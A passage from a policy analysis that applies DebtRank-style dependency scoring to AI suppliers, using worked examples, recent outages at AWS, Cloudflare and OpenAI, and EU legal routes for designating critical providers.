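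For 183 European banks between 2008 and 2013, the revised method gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original method did. Bardoscia and colleagues had only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they averaged the results across 100 reconstructed networks. They also found that the banks that could do the most damage were the most vulnerable to damage from others. G is similar, since it causes the largest loss and is harmed whenever either model fails.

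In a network with loops, a small loss could keep growing as it goes round. Bardoscia and colleagues show that this depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. The loss dies away if that eigenvalue is below 1, but if it is above 1, the loss grows until at least one node fails completely. If three services each depend on the other two with a weight of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 1.2, so even a minor fault would eventually stop one of them. The example network has no loops, so its losses always die away.

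*What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) still uses the original version of DebtRank, partly because it is more widely used. For designation, the revised version seems better, because undercounting late losses tends to underrate suppliers in the densely interconnected parts of the network, where outages are hardest to foresee.

Both versions assume that losses are proportional, so a gateway running at 70% of capacity causes its customers 30% of the loss that a complete failure would. Software often doesn't behave like that, because a customer may manage until delays reach a certain point and then give up. *Distress Propagation in Complex Networks* (Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues, 2016) replaces the proportional rule with a family of curves for this reason.

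Suppose B and C lose nothing until G has lost a certain share of its capacity, and beyond that point lose as much as if G had failed completely.

| Rule for B and C | G | L | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are proportional | 0.430 | 0.329 | 0.280 | 0.258 |
| They stop using G once it has lost a quarter of its capacity | 0.430 | 0.630 | 0.280 | 0.430 |
| They stop using G once it has lost half its capacity | 0.430 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.430 |

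When L fails, G loses 0.3 of its capacity, which is above the first limit and below the second. L therefore ranks first under one rule and last under the other. No other assumption tested here changes the large model's rank as much, and a regulator can check this one only by finding out how customers cope with a slow or partly working gateway.

Proportional rules also assume that a shortage is spread evenly among customers. But if G loses 30% of its calls when L fails, those calls might all belong to B. If B and C send equal numbers of calls, B would then lose 0.54 of its work and C would lose none, and L's score would be 0.362. If the lost calls all belonged to C, L's score would be 0.296. The ranking is the same in both cases, so this assumption matters less.

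### When the fallback fails too

Fixed weights are a more serious problem, because a weight is often low due to a replacement that could fail at the same time. In the fallback variant, S's score was only 0.043 because L could take over most of its work. If S and L fail together, for example through a shared flaw, DebtRank with the same weights gives a loss of 0.372, the sum of their separate scores. But G then has no fallback, so it loses 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 of its capacity, and the true loss is 0.587.

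In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) found much more extreme cases in Ecuador's supply network, which they reconstructed from tax records on 86,385 firms. They used the method of Diem and colleagues, in which a supplier becomes harder to replace as its competitors fail. Under DebtRank, a joint failure cannot do more damage than the separate failures combined. In Ecuador, the separate failures of one pair of firms would reduce output by a total of 0.36%, but their joint failure would reduce it by 94%, about 257 times as much.

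The pair was a small supplier to a very important firm and a large company in the same industry. Customers could replace the small supplier as long as the large company was working. The two did not have to trade with each other, so a map of dependencies could show them as unconnected. The AI equivalent would be a little-known model and the big provider that everyone plans to switch to.

Such pairs are rare. Of two million random pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times as much damage together as separately, and joint effects raised the average damage from a pair by 0.71%. Fialkowski and colleagues leave out prices, stocks and the time firms need to adapt, so they regard the largest losses as upper bounds. A regulator could start by testing each important AI supplier together with the replacement its customers have named, and would not need to test every pair. The list will be short if the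 records on fallbacks are good.

A fallback can also fail because everyone switches to it at once, as in the stress test by Pandey and Singh. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several model providers, describes similar surges of repeated requests.

The loss is larger if the fallback overloads L. When S fails and G sends its calls to L, 0.8 of G's work depends on L instead of 0.3. If the extra traffic reduces L's capacity by a fifth, G loses 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, and A loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 although it never used S. The total loss is 0.152, which is more than three times the 0.043 calculated with fixed weights but well below the 0.258 without a fallback. If L lost more than about 40% of its capacity, the total loss would be higher with the fallback than without it.

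### How long the failure lasts

DebtRank does not account for how long a failure lasts, so its scores can mislead when failures differ in length. The weights in the example are for a 24-hour outage, and the score is the share of value lost during that outage. If L fails for only four hours, the shopping assistant has no time to switch to its second model, so the weight from L to A rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the other weights unchanged, L's score rises from 0.329 to 0.369. The four-hour outage scores higher, although the 24-hour outage does more than five times as much damage.

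Multiplying the score by the length of the outage corrects this. Suppose the weights stay the same, and G usually recovers in two hours and T in ten. An outage at G causes the loss of 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 hours of the whole network's work, and one at T causes the loss of 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 hours, so T ranks higher. The regulator would need a history of real outages to estimate recovery times properly, and a supplier that has never had a long outage may look safer than it is.

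### Similar work on AI networks

Nobody appears to have published a DebtRank ranking of model providers, tool servers and orchestrators, or applied the index of Diem and colleagues to them. The literature review in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) found no earlier study that dealt with AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents together, though research since then has come closer.

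*Recursive Governance* (2026) represents a company's agents as a network and raises an agent's risk score for upstream agents that have failed (a penalty of 15) or been blocked (5). The score can be used to warn an operator that an agent may be working with bad data, but it doesn't estimate how much would be lost, because the links have no weights.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) comes closest to a loss ranking. It simulates attacks on AI vendors that serve banks, using synthetic data on 60 vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between them and 1,400 loans between banks. A compromised vendor disrupts its customers, and badly disrupted banks pass losses on to their lenders. Leytes cites DebtRank but uses a different model, in which how far the damage spreads depends on chance.

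Failures of the most critical vendors caused average losses of about $1.6 trillion in this simulation, over eight times as much as failures of middling ones, although their criticality scores were only about three times as high. Doubling a top vendor's repair time raised the average loss to $2.3 trillion. When two top vendors failed together, the loss was $3.0 trillion, slightly less than twice the loss from one. This is expected because banks in the model can't switch vendors, so a second failure doesn't take away a fallback.

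Leytes makes clear that none of these amounts is a forecast. The way the attacks spread also makes little sense for ordinary outages. A compromised vendor can infect any vendor that shares a customer with it, and because most vendors share customers, a single attack usually reaches many of them. That might happen if attackers stole a bank's passwords and used them against its other suppliers, but in an ordinary outage, one vendor's servers don't stop because a competitor's have.

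Leytes also tested how well different scores identify dangerous vendors, meaning those that set off a cascade. Given one dangerous vendor and one that wasn't, a score based on links to the largest banks ranked the dangerous one higher about 74% of the time. Simulating each vendor's failure did so 79% of the time, and a machine-learning model that also used records of past incidents did so 82% of the time. It is encouraging for DebtRank that simulation did better than the score based on bank links. The further gain from incident records is weaker evidence, because Leytes generated the cascades partly from incident severity, which made those records likely to help.

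*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is more theoretical. Nagaraj and Lee argue that dividing a network of agents into separate parts can limit how far a failure spreads, but does not remove the risk from a model that all the parts share. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real deployments as the central open problem. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own.

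The example network behaves as they predict. Suppose B and C each get their own gateway, and both gateways use L and S with the same weights as before. The loss would be 0.27 if B's gateway failed and 0.16 if C's did, compared with 0.43 for their shared gateway. The two models' scores would stay the same, so L would rank first with 0.329.

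## Checking a ranking and turning it into a designation

A ranking predicts how much damage each supplier's failure would do, so a regulator can check it against real failures. Several large outages affected AI services in 2025 and 2026, and the operators published their own accounts of three of them.

### Three outages

The longest disruption began late on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database in northern Virginia that many of Amazon's other cloud services rely on. Automated processes maintain a list of the network addresses customers use to reach DynamoDB. One process had fallen behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses.

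Amazon restored DynamoDB in just under three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that starts new servers also depended on DynamoDB and had a backlog when the database came back. To clear it, engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of the system. Converge Digest reported that more than 75 Amazon services were affected, including SageMaker, a platform for building machine-learning models.

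Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, failed a month later, on 18 November. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file that its software uses to tell human visitors from bots. A change to a database's permissions doubled the file's size, pushing it over a built-in limit and crashing the software. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video service Sora among the affected services, and adds that Claude reportedly had problems too.

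According to OpenAI's more precise account of that morning, its websites failed for some users for about three hours because of a fault at a networking provider, but its mobile apps kept working, and so did its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. An employee using ChatGPT in a browser could have lost access, but an airline whose assistant used the API would not have. The edge from Cloudflare to OpenAI therefore had a high weight for OpenAI's websites and zero weight for its API.

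In the third case, the fault was in a model provider's own computing. On 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update on rented servers disconnected many of the chips that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for business customers' software, and that the worst period lasted six hours the next morning.

The table applies three tests to the suppliers that failed. As before, it extends the AI Act's user test to services that aren't models.

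| Outage | Worst period | Over 10^25 operations | At least 10,000 business users | Dependency ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours in all | No figure | Yes | Would flag the company, but probably not DynamoDB |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | No figure | Yes | Would flag it if the map includes network providers |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | About 6 hours | Yes, almost certainly | Yes | Would flag it |

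Dependence data collected before the outages pointed to two of these companies, AWS and Cloudflare. European supervisors named AWS under DORA a month after its outage, but they had started from registers that financial firms filed in the spring. Sohail had found most of a sample of public tool servers on Cloudflare's network before it failed. The compute test would have missed both companies. Cloudflare's faulty file fed a machine-learning model, but that model had only about 60 inputs, so its training compute must be negligible compared with 10^25 operations.

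No one could have identified DynamoDB itself from this data, because only Amazon knew how its services depended on one another. Even Amazon seems to have missed some dependencies. Customers of its data-analysis service Redshift in every region of the world temporarily lost one way of logging in because a defect sent those logins through northern Virginia.

### Coincidence or common cause

It can be hard to tell which supplier caused an outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

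The failures of Grok and Claude may have been linked. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. The two companies' troubles also began within minutes of each other, whereas OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour later. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* says it is unclear which partners the outage affected, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no demonstrated shared cause.

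Two services can fail at the same time without one depending on the other. During Cloudflare's November outage, the company's status page also went down, even though another company hosted it and it didn't depend on Cloudflare. Some engineers mistook this coincidence for a sign of an attack on both.

A ranking depends heavily on which explanation is right. If Claude failed because of Memphis, the map needs an edge from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, and a company that keeps Grok as its fallback for Claude has much less protection than it thinks. If the failures were independent, the map needs no new edge, though the company would still have been without service that morning, as CircleID points out. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* adds that the errors affected both the restricted Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1, which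 is a reason to treat the provider as the node for this kind of failure.

Operators don't always name the supplier at fault. BTW Media reported that after one incident affected 12 components of OpenAI's interface for businesses, OpenAI was working on a repair with an infrastructure provider it had not identified. The chain of suppliers can also be longer than customers expect. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, describes how a failure at Google Cloud in June 2025 took down some of Cloudflare's services.

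### What a few outages can prove

Finance provides a larger sample. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) attributes 29% of them to failures at third parties. The third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as technology suppliers.

That comes to about 980 reports but far fewer separate failures, because each firm affected by an event files its own report. Suppose 71 banks each have an internal fault, and one supplier's failure affects another 29. Third parties then account for 29% of the reports but only one of the 72 events. The count of reports is still useful for estimating harm, since it roughly shows how many firms each cause affected. The count excludes about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because their final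 reports had not arrived in time.

Fewer than 18% of the incidents affected other financial firms that dealt with the reporting firm. This is consistent with Kaufman and Scott's view that common shocks are more frequent than chain reactions in banking. It may also mean that firms can't see effects far down the chain.

A ranking covers only the nodes that somebody thought to include, and a map of technology contracts would miss some of the largest disruptions. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the main banks' data centres ran on generators, but many customers could not reach their banks because they had no internet connection.

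A few famous outages are also weak evidence about which ranking is best. AWS, Cloudflare and OpenAI are so large that almost any measure of users or dependence would put them near the top. The measures differ on suppliers like the three-person address checker, whose failure hardly any newspaper will report. A year without a serious failure doesn't prove a ranking wrong either, because the ranking predicts how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is. A supplier with a one-in-five chance of a serious failure each year has a 64% chance of getting through two years without one. Operators also learn from outages. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could repair it, so the same outage is unlikely to happen again and provide a second test of the ranking.

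A regulator can learn more by checking the weights than by checking the ranks. Suppose the address tool T in the example network goes down for a day. The map predicts that the shopping assistant A will lose 0.2 of its work, the insurance service C 0.5 and the ambulance dispatcher D everything. Afterwards, their logs record losses of 0.25, 0.1 and 1. The total is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.220, compared with a prediction of 0.280. Most of the error comes from C, which evidently has a better fallback than it reported. With the corrected weights, T falls from third place to last, behind the small model S at 0.258.

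One outage at a supplier with 400 customers would allow 400 such comparisons. The European Supervisory Authorities plan to analyse incident reports together with DORA's register of contracts, which would make this check possible in finance.

### Where to draw the line

The example network's scores are 0.430 for the gateway G, 0.329 for the large model L, 0.280 for T and 0.258 for S. A regulator using a fixed cut-off of 0.3 would designate G and L. A fixed cut-off keeps a supplier's status from depending on how its competitors rank. But scores are shares of the network's total value, so they change when the network grows. If new applications that use none of the four suppliers doubled the total value, all four scores would halve and none of the four would reach 0.3, although an outage at G would do as much harm as before. The regulator can avoid this by setting the cut-off in absolute terms,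 such as euros or hours of essential service lost.

Designating a fixed number of top suppliers suits a regulator with a few dozen staff, because the regulator knows its workload in advance. In the example, the top two are again G and L. If the regulator then discovers the hidden edge through which T depends on S, S rises to 0.510 and the top two become S and G. L loses its designation although its score is still 0.329. Such a rule also designates the full number of suppliers even if none is especially dangerous.

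A share-of-loss rule selects the smallest group of suppliers that accounts for most of the possible damage. If all four suppliers failed together, the original network would lose 0.85 of its value. Suppose the regulator wants a group whose joint failure would cause at least three quarters of that loss, or about 0.638. G and L together would cause a loss of 0.63, just below the threshold, while G and T would cause 0.65. The rule therefore selects G and T. L does more damage than T on its own, but much of that damage passes through G, which is already in the group.

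That is a sensible way to choose which suppliers to inspect if the budget allows only two inspections, but it is a poor basis for legal duties. T's lawyers would ask why their client is on the list when a more damaging supplier isn't, and the regulator would have to answer that T was listed because of who its neighbours happen to be. A fixed absolute threshold seems the fairest of the three, provided the regulator can get enough staff for however many suppliers cross it.

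### Suppliers near the line

Some suppliers will score close to any cutoff, and the weights are estimates. The table shows how the scores change if every weight in the example network is 10% too high or too low, with weights capped at 1.

| Supplier | Score | If true weights are 10% lower | If true weights are 10% higher | Against a cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.473 | Above in every case |
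| L | 0.329 | 0.284 | 0.376 | Uncertain |
| T | 0.280 | 0.252 | 0.298 | Below in every case |
| S | 0.258 | 0.209 | 0.312 | Uncertain |

L and S are in a grey zone, where plausible errors could put them on either side of the line. With errors of 20%, T is in the zone too, and only G stays on one side. These are extreme cases, since errors would rarely all be in the same direction, but 10% is optimistic for weights that customers have guessed.

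Errors in the model itself can be larger. L ranked first or last depending on how long G's customers kept using a partly working gateway. Data from real outages could help settle how long customers do this. Error rates for OpenAI's business customers peaked at about 25% in June 2025, so researchers could use those customers' logs to count how many carried on and how many gave up.

For a supplier in the grey zone, the regulator should first try to get better data, for example by asking the largest customers to test their fallbacks. If it still can't tell whether the supplier is critical, it has to compare the cost of designating one that isn't with the cost of missing one that is. Suppose designation costs €2 million, and designating a supplier that really is critical avoids an expected loss of €10 million. Designation is then worthwhile if the chance that the supplier is critical is more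 than 20%. With such costs, S might belong on the list even though its best estimate is below the line.

Suppliers near the threshold could also go on and off the list at every review. A regulator can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for leaving the list than for joining it. It might designate a supplier at 0.3 and release it only after two consecutive reviews below 0.25.

### One list or two

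A rule that designates only systems passing both a compute test and a dependence test would miss the clearest cases of the danger each test is meant to catch. One is a laboratory's unreleased model, which nobody depends on yet, and the other is the address checker, which has no training compute. In the example network, L passes both tests and G passes only the dependence test, so the rule would designate L alone.

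If passing either test is enough, L, G and the unreleased model would all be designated. But one list usually comes with one set of duties, so G's operator would have to test whether its routing software could help somebody build a weapon, and the unreleased model's laboratory would have to write a plan for moving customers elsewhere even though it has none.

Two lists with different duties avoid this. Shelby draws a similar distinction between rules on whether an AI system is trustworthy and rules on whether a service can survive without it. A bank can be unable to operate if its provider withdraws a model, even if that model is accurate, fair and well documented. Shelby adds that different departments usually handle the two sets of rules and rarely share a register, so an AI system can pass every quality check before anyone considers what would replace it.

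The capability list would carry the duties the AI Act already imposes, such as evaluations and protection against theft. The dependence list would require suppliers to test their recovery plans, warn customers before retiring a model version, help customers leave, and report incidents and their causes. L would be on both lists and G only on the dependence list.

The duty to report causes would give a regulator information that companies may not publish voluntarily. Cloudflare and Amazon published long technical explanations of their outages, but Engadget notes that SpaceXAI did not disclose what went wrong in Memphis. With confidential reports from all three companies, a regulator could have worked out whether the failures of 3 September were connected.

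Imposing duties on a supplier won't make its customers resilient, though. In the fallback variant, G's preparation reduced the damage from losing S, rather than anything S's developer did. Some duties therefore have to fall on the customers where essential services are involved.

### Gaming, uncertainty and incumbents

One way a company can try to stay off a dependence list is to split up. A gateway that would cross the threshold might divide its customers between two subsidiaries that each fall below it. DORA's supervisors already assess groups as a whole, and an AI regulator should do the same if the subsidiaries share a login system, code or staff, because they would then probably fail together. If the subsidiaries are truly separate, the split has made large failures less likely, and the regulator should give the company a lower score.

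Hiding subcontractors is easier, but a regulator that collects data from both suppliers and their customers can still learn of them, because a hidden supplier has to report its customers. Penalties for false reports would help, as would requiring operators to name the supplier to the regulator after any serious outage.

Claiming a fallback that exists only on paper is probably the most tempting trick, because a single claim can change a score so much. If G stated that L could take over its calls to S, S's score would fall by about five sixths. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has let the alternative decay, as when a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and then scraps the old rules. Human staff count as a fallback only if there are enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise doing it.

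Even a real fallback can fail the first time it is needed. During Amazon's outage, the site where customers ask for technical support switched to another region as designed, but another component then sent it faulty account data that locked out legitimate users. A regulator should therefore count only fallbacks that a firm has recently tested with realistic traffic.

A more serious complaint is that firms can't predict their own status. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, but S's developer can't calculate its dependence score, which could suddenly double because of what T's operator has built. The regulator can publish its method, show each supplier a provisional score with the main reasons for it, and allow time to object and comply. It can't show the supplier all the data, which would reveal how other companies' systems work, so an independent reviewer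 might have to check the confidential part. Some uncertainty would remain, which is a disadvantage compared with a compute threshold.

Some also fear that designation protects large companies. Customers might treat a place on the list as an official seal of quality, or assume that the government would never let a listed supplier fail. Large firms can also afford compliance more easily than small ones. The effect on competition depends largely on the duties that come with designation. If a designated supplier has to let customers take their data and settings elsewhere, designation helps its competitors, most of which would not be on the list.

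The fear is more justified for the small suppliers that a dependence test is supposed to find. The address checker has three employees, and a full set of audits and reports could put it out of business, causing the outage that the designation was meant to prevent. The regulator would do better to ask very little of a firm like this, perhaps a copy of its code and data in safekeeping and prompt notice of trouble, and to require its most important customers to arrange a second supplier.

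### How far the AI Act could stretch

The AI Act gives the European Commission some room to take dependence into account. Article 51(1)(b) lets it designate a model for an equivalent impact. Article 52(4), in the Commission's consolidated text, lets it amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. For instance, it could add a criterion for the share of an essential service in the EU that would stop within 24 hours if the model became unavailable.

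The best argument for such a criterion is that the annex already counts business users and end users, so a measure of how badly those users would suffer could be seen as a more exact version of reach. The power to amend covers "specifying and updating" the criteria, and adding this measure would arguably do both.

The definition of systemic risk is the main obstacle. On the reading of Article 3(65) that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models pose significantly more of it than less advanced ones do. Outages often don't meet that condition. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can't change the essential elements of a law, so the Commission could not use the annex to rewrite the definition.

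A dependency criterion would therefore be safest as supporting evidence about a model that is already close to the frontier. Suppose S, which took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, did nearly as well as the leading models on benchmarks. Evidence that hospitals and insurers could not work without it might then be enough to justify designating it. The small firm's model on which 60 payment companies depend took only 10^24 operations, and if its abilities were ordinary, a court would probably overturn a designation based on dependence alone.

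Even a successful designation would impose mostly the wrong duties, because the Act doesn't require a provider to keep its service running or to help customers switch.

Neither article can cover T or G. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate "a general-purpose AI model", and a new criterion in the annex would only change how it chooses among such models. An address tool contains no model, and a gateway that routes calls to other companies' models is not itself a model. If an orchestrator's developer had trained a general-purpose model to split up the work, the Commission could designate that model but not the rest of the software. Annex XIII mentions the tools a model can use, but only as evidence about the model.

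### Routes through other laws

DORA and the British regime for critical third parties avoid this problem because they designate companies that supply technology services. Shelby notes that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA. The authorities could therefore designate the provider of a model, gateway or tool server if enough of the financial sector depended on it, but neither regime counts customers in other sectors.

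The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law of 2022, covers many more sectors, including health, energy and transport. It also covers cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks, which carry traffic for other companies' websites. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organizations, but it includes smaller ones in the listed categories if, for example, a disruption could cause a significant systemic risk or they are a country's only provider of an essential service. These exceptions are close to a dependence test. The directive's duties are also suitable because they include business continuity, supply-chain security and an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

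A supplier must fit one of the categories listed in the directive. A hosted model, a gateway or a remote tool server might count as a cloud service, but the directive doesn't mention any of them, and national authorities could disagree about whether they qualify.

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. It normally identifies them by size and number of users, but the Commission can look beyond those figures. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported in October that the Commission had drafted, but not yet adopted, decisions to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Neither service meets the usual thresholds, so the Commission relied instead on their large, long-standing customer bases, which find it costly to switch, and on their hold over new demand for AI computing.

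If the Commission designates Amazon and Microsoft, its decisions will be a useful precedent for designating a supplier because its customers can't easily leave. The resulting duties would require both companies to make their services work with rivals' services and let customers move their data. That should lower dependency weights over time, although it wouldn't oblige either company to recover faster from an outage. Amazon has argued that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that further rules could deter investment.

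| Law | Could it cover a model provider? | Could it cover a tool server or gateway? | Main limit | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Yes, through its models | No | Risk must be tied to high-impact capabilities | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| DORA | Yes | Yes | Counts only financial customers | Oversight of risks to continuity |
| UK critical third parties regime | Yes | Yes | Concerns only the financial system | Risk management, incident communication |
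| NIS2 Directive | Possibly, as a cloud service | Possibly, as a cloud service | Listed categories, mostly larger firms | Continuity, supply-chain security, incident reports |
| Digital Markets Act | Possibly, as a cloud service or virtual assistant | Only if it is a major gateway between businesses and customers | Meant for large platforms | Data portability, work with rivals, no self-preference |

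In the example network, G serves an insurer and a language tutor. DORA's supervisors could count the insurer but not the tutor. T serves the insurer, a shop and an ambulance dispatcher. The dispatcher's operator may have to manage risks from its suppliers under NIS2, but that would not put T itself under supervision. The EU would need a new law to designate either supplier for the damage it could do across all its customers. That law would have to cover services in every sector, whether or not they contain a model.
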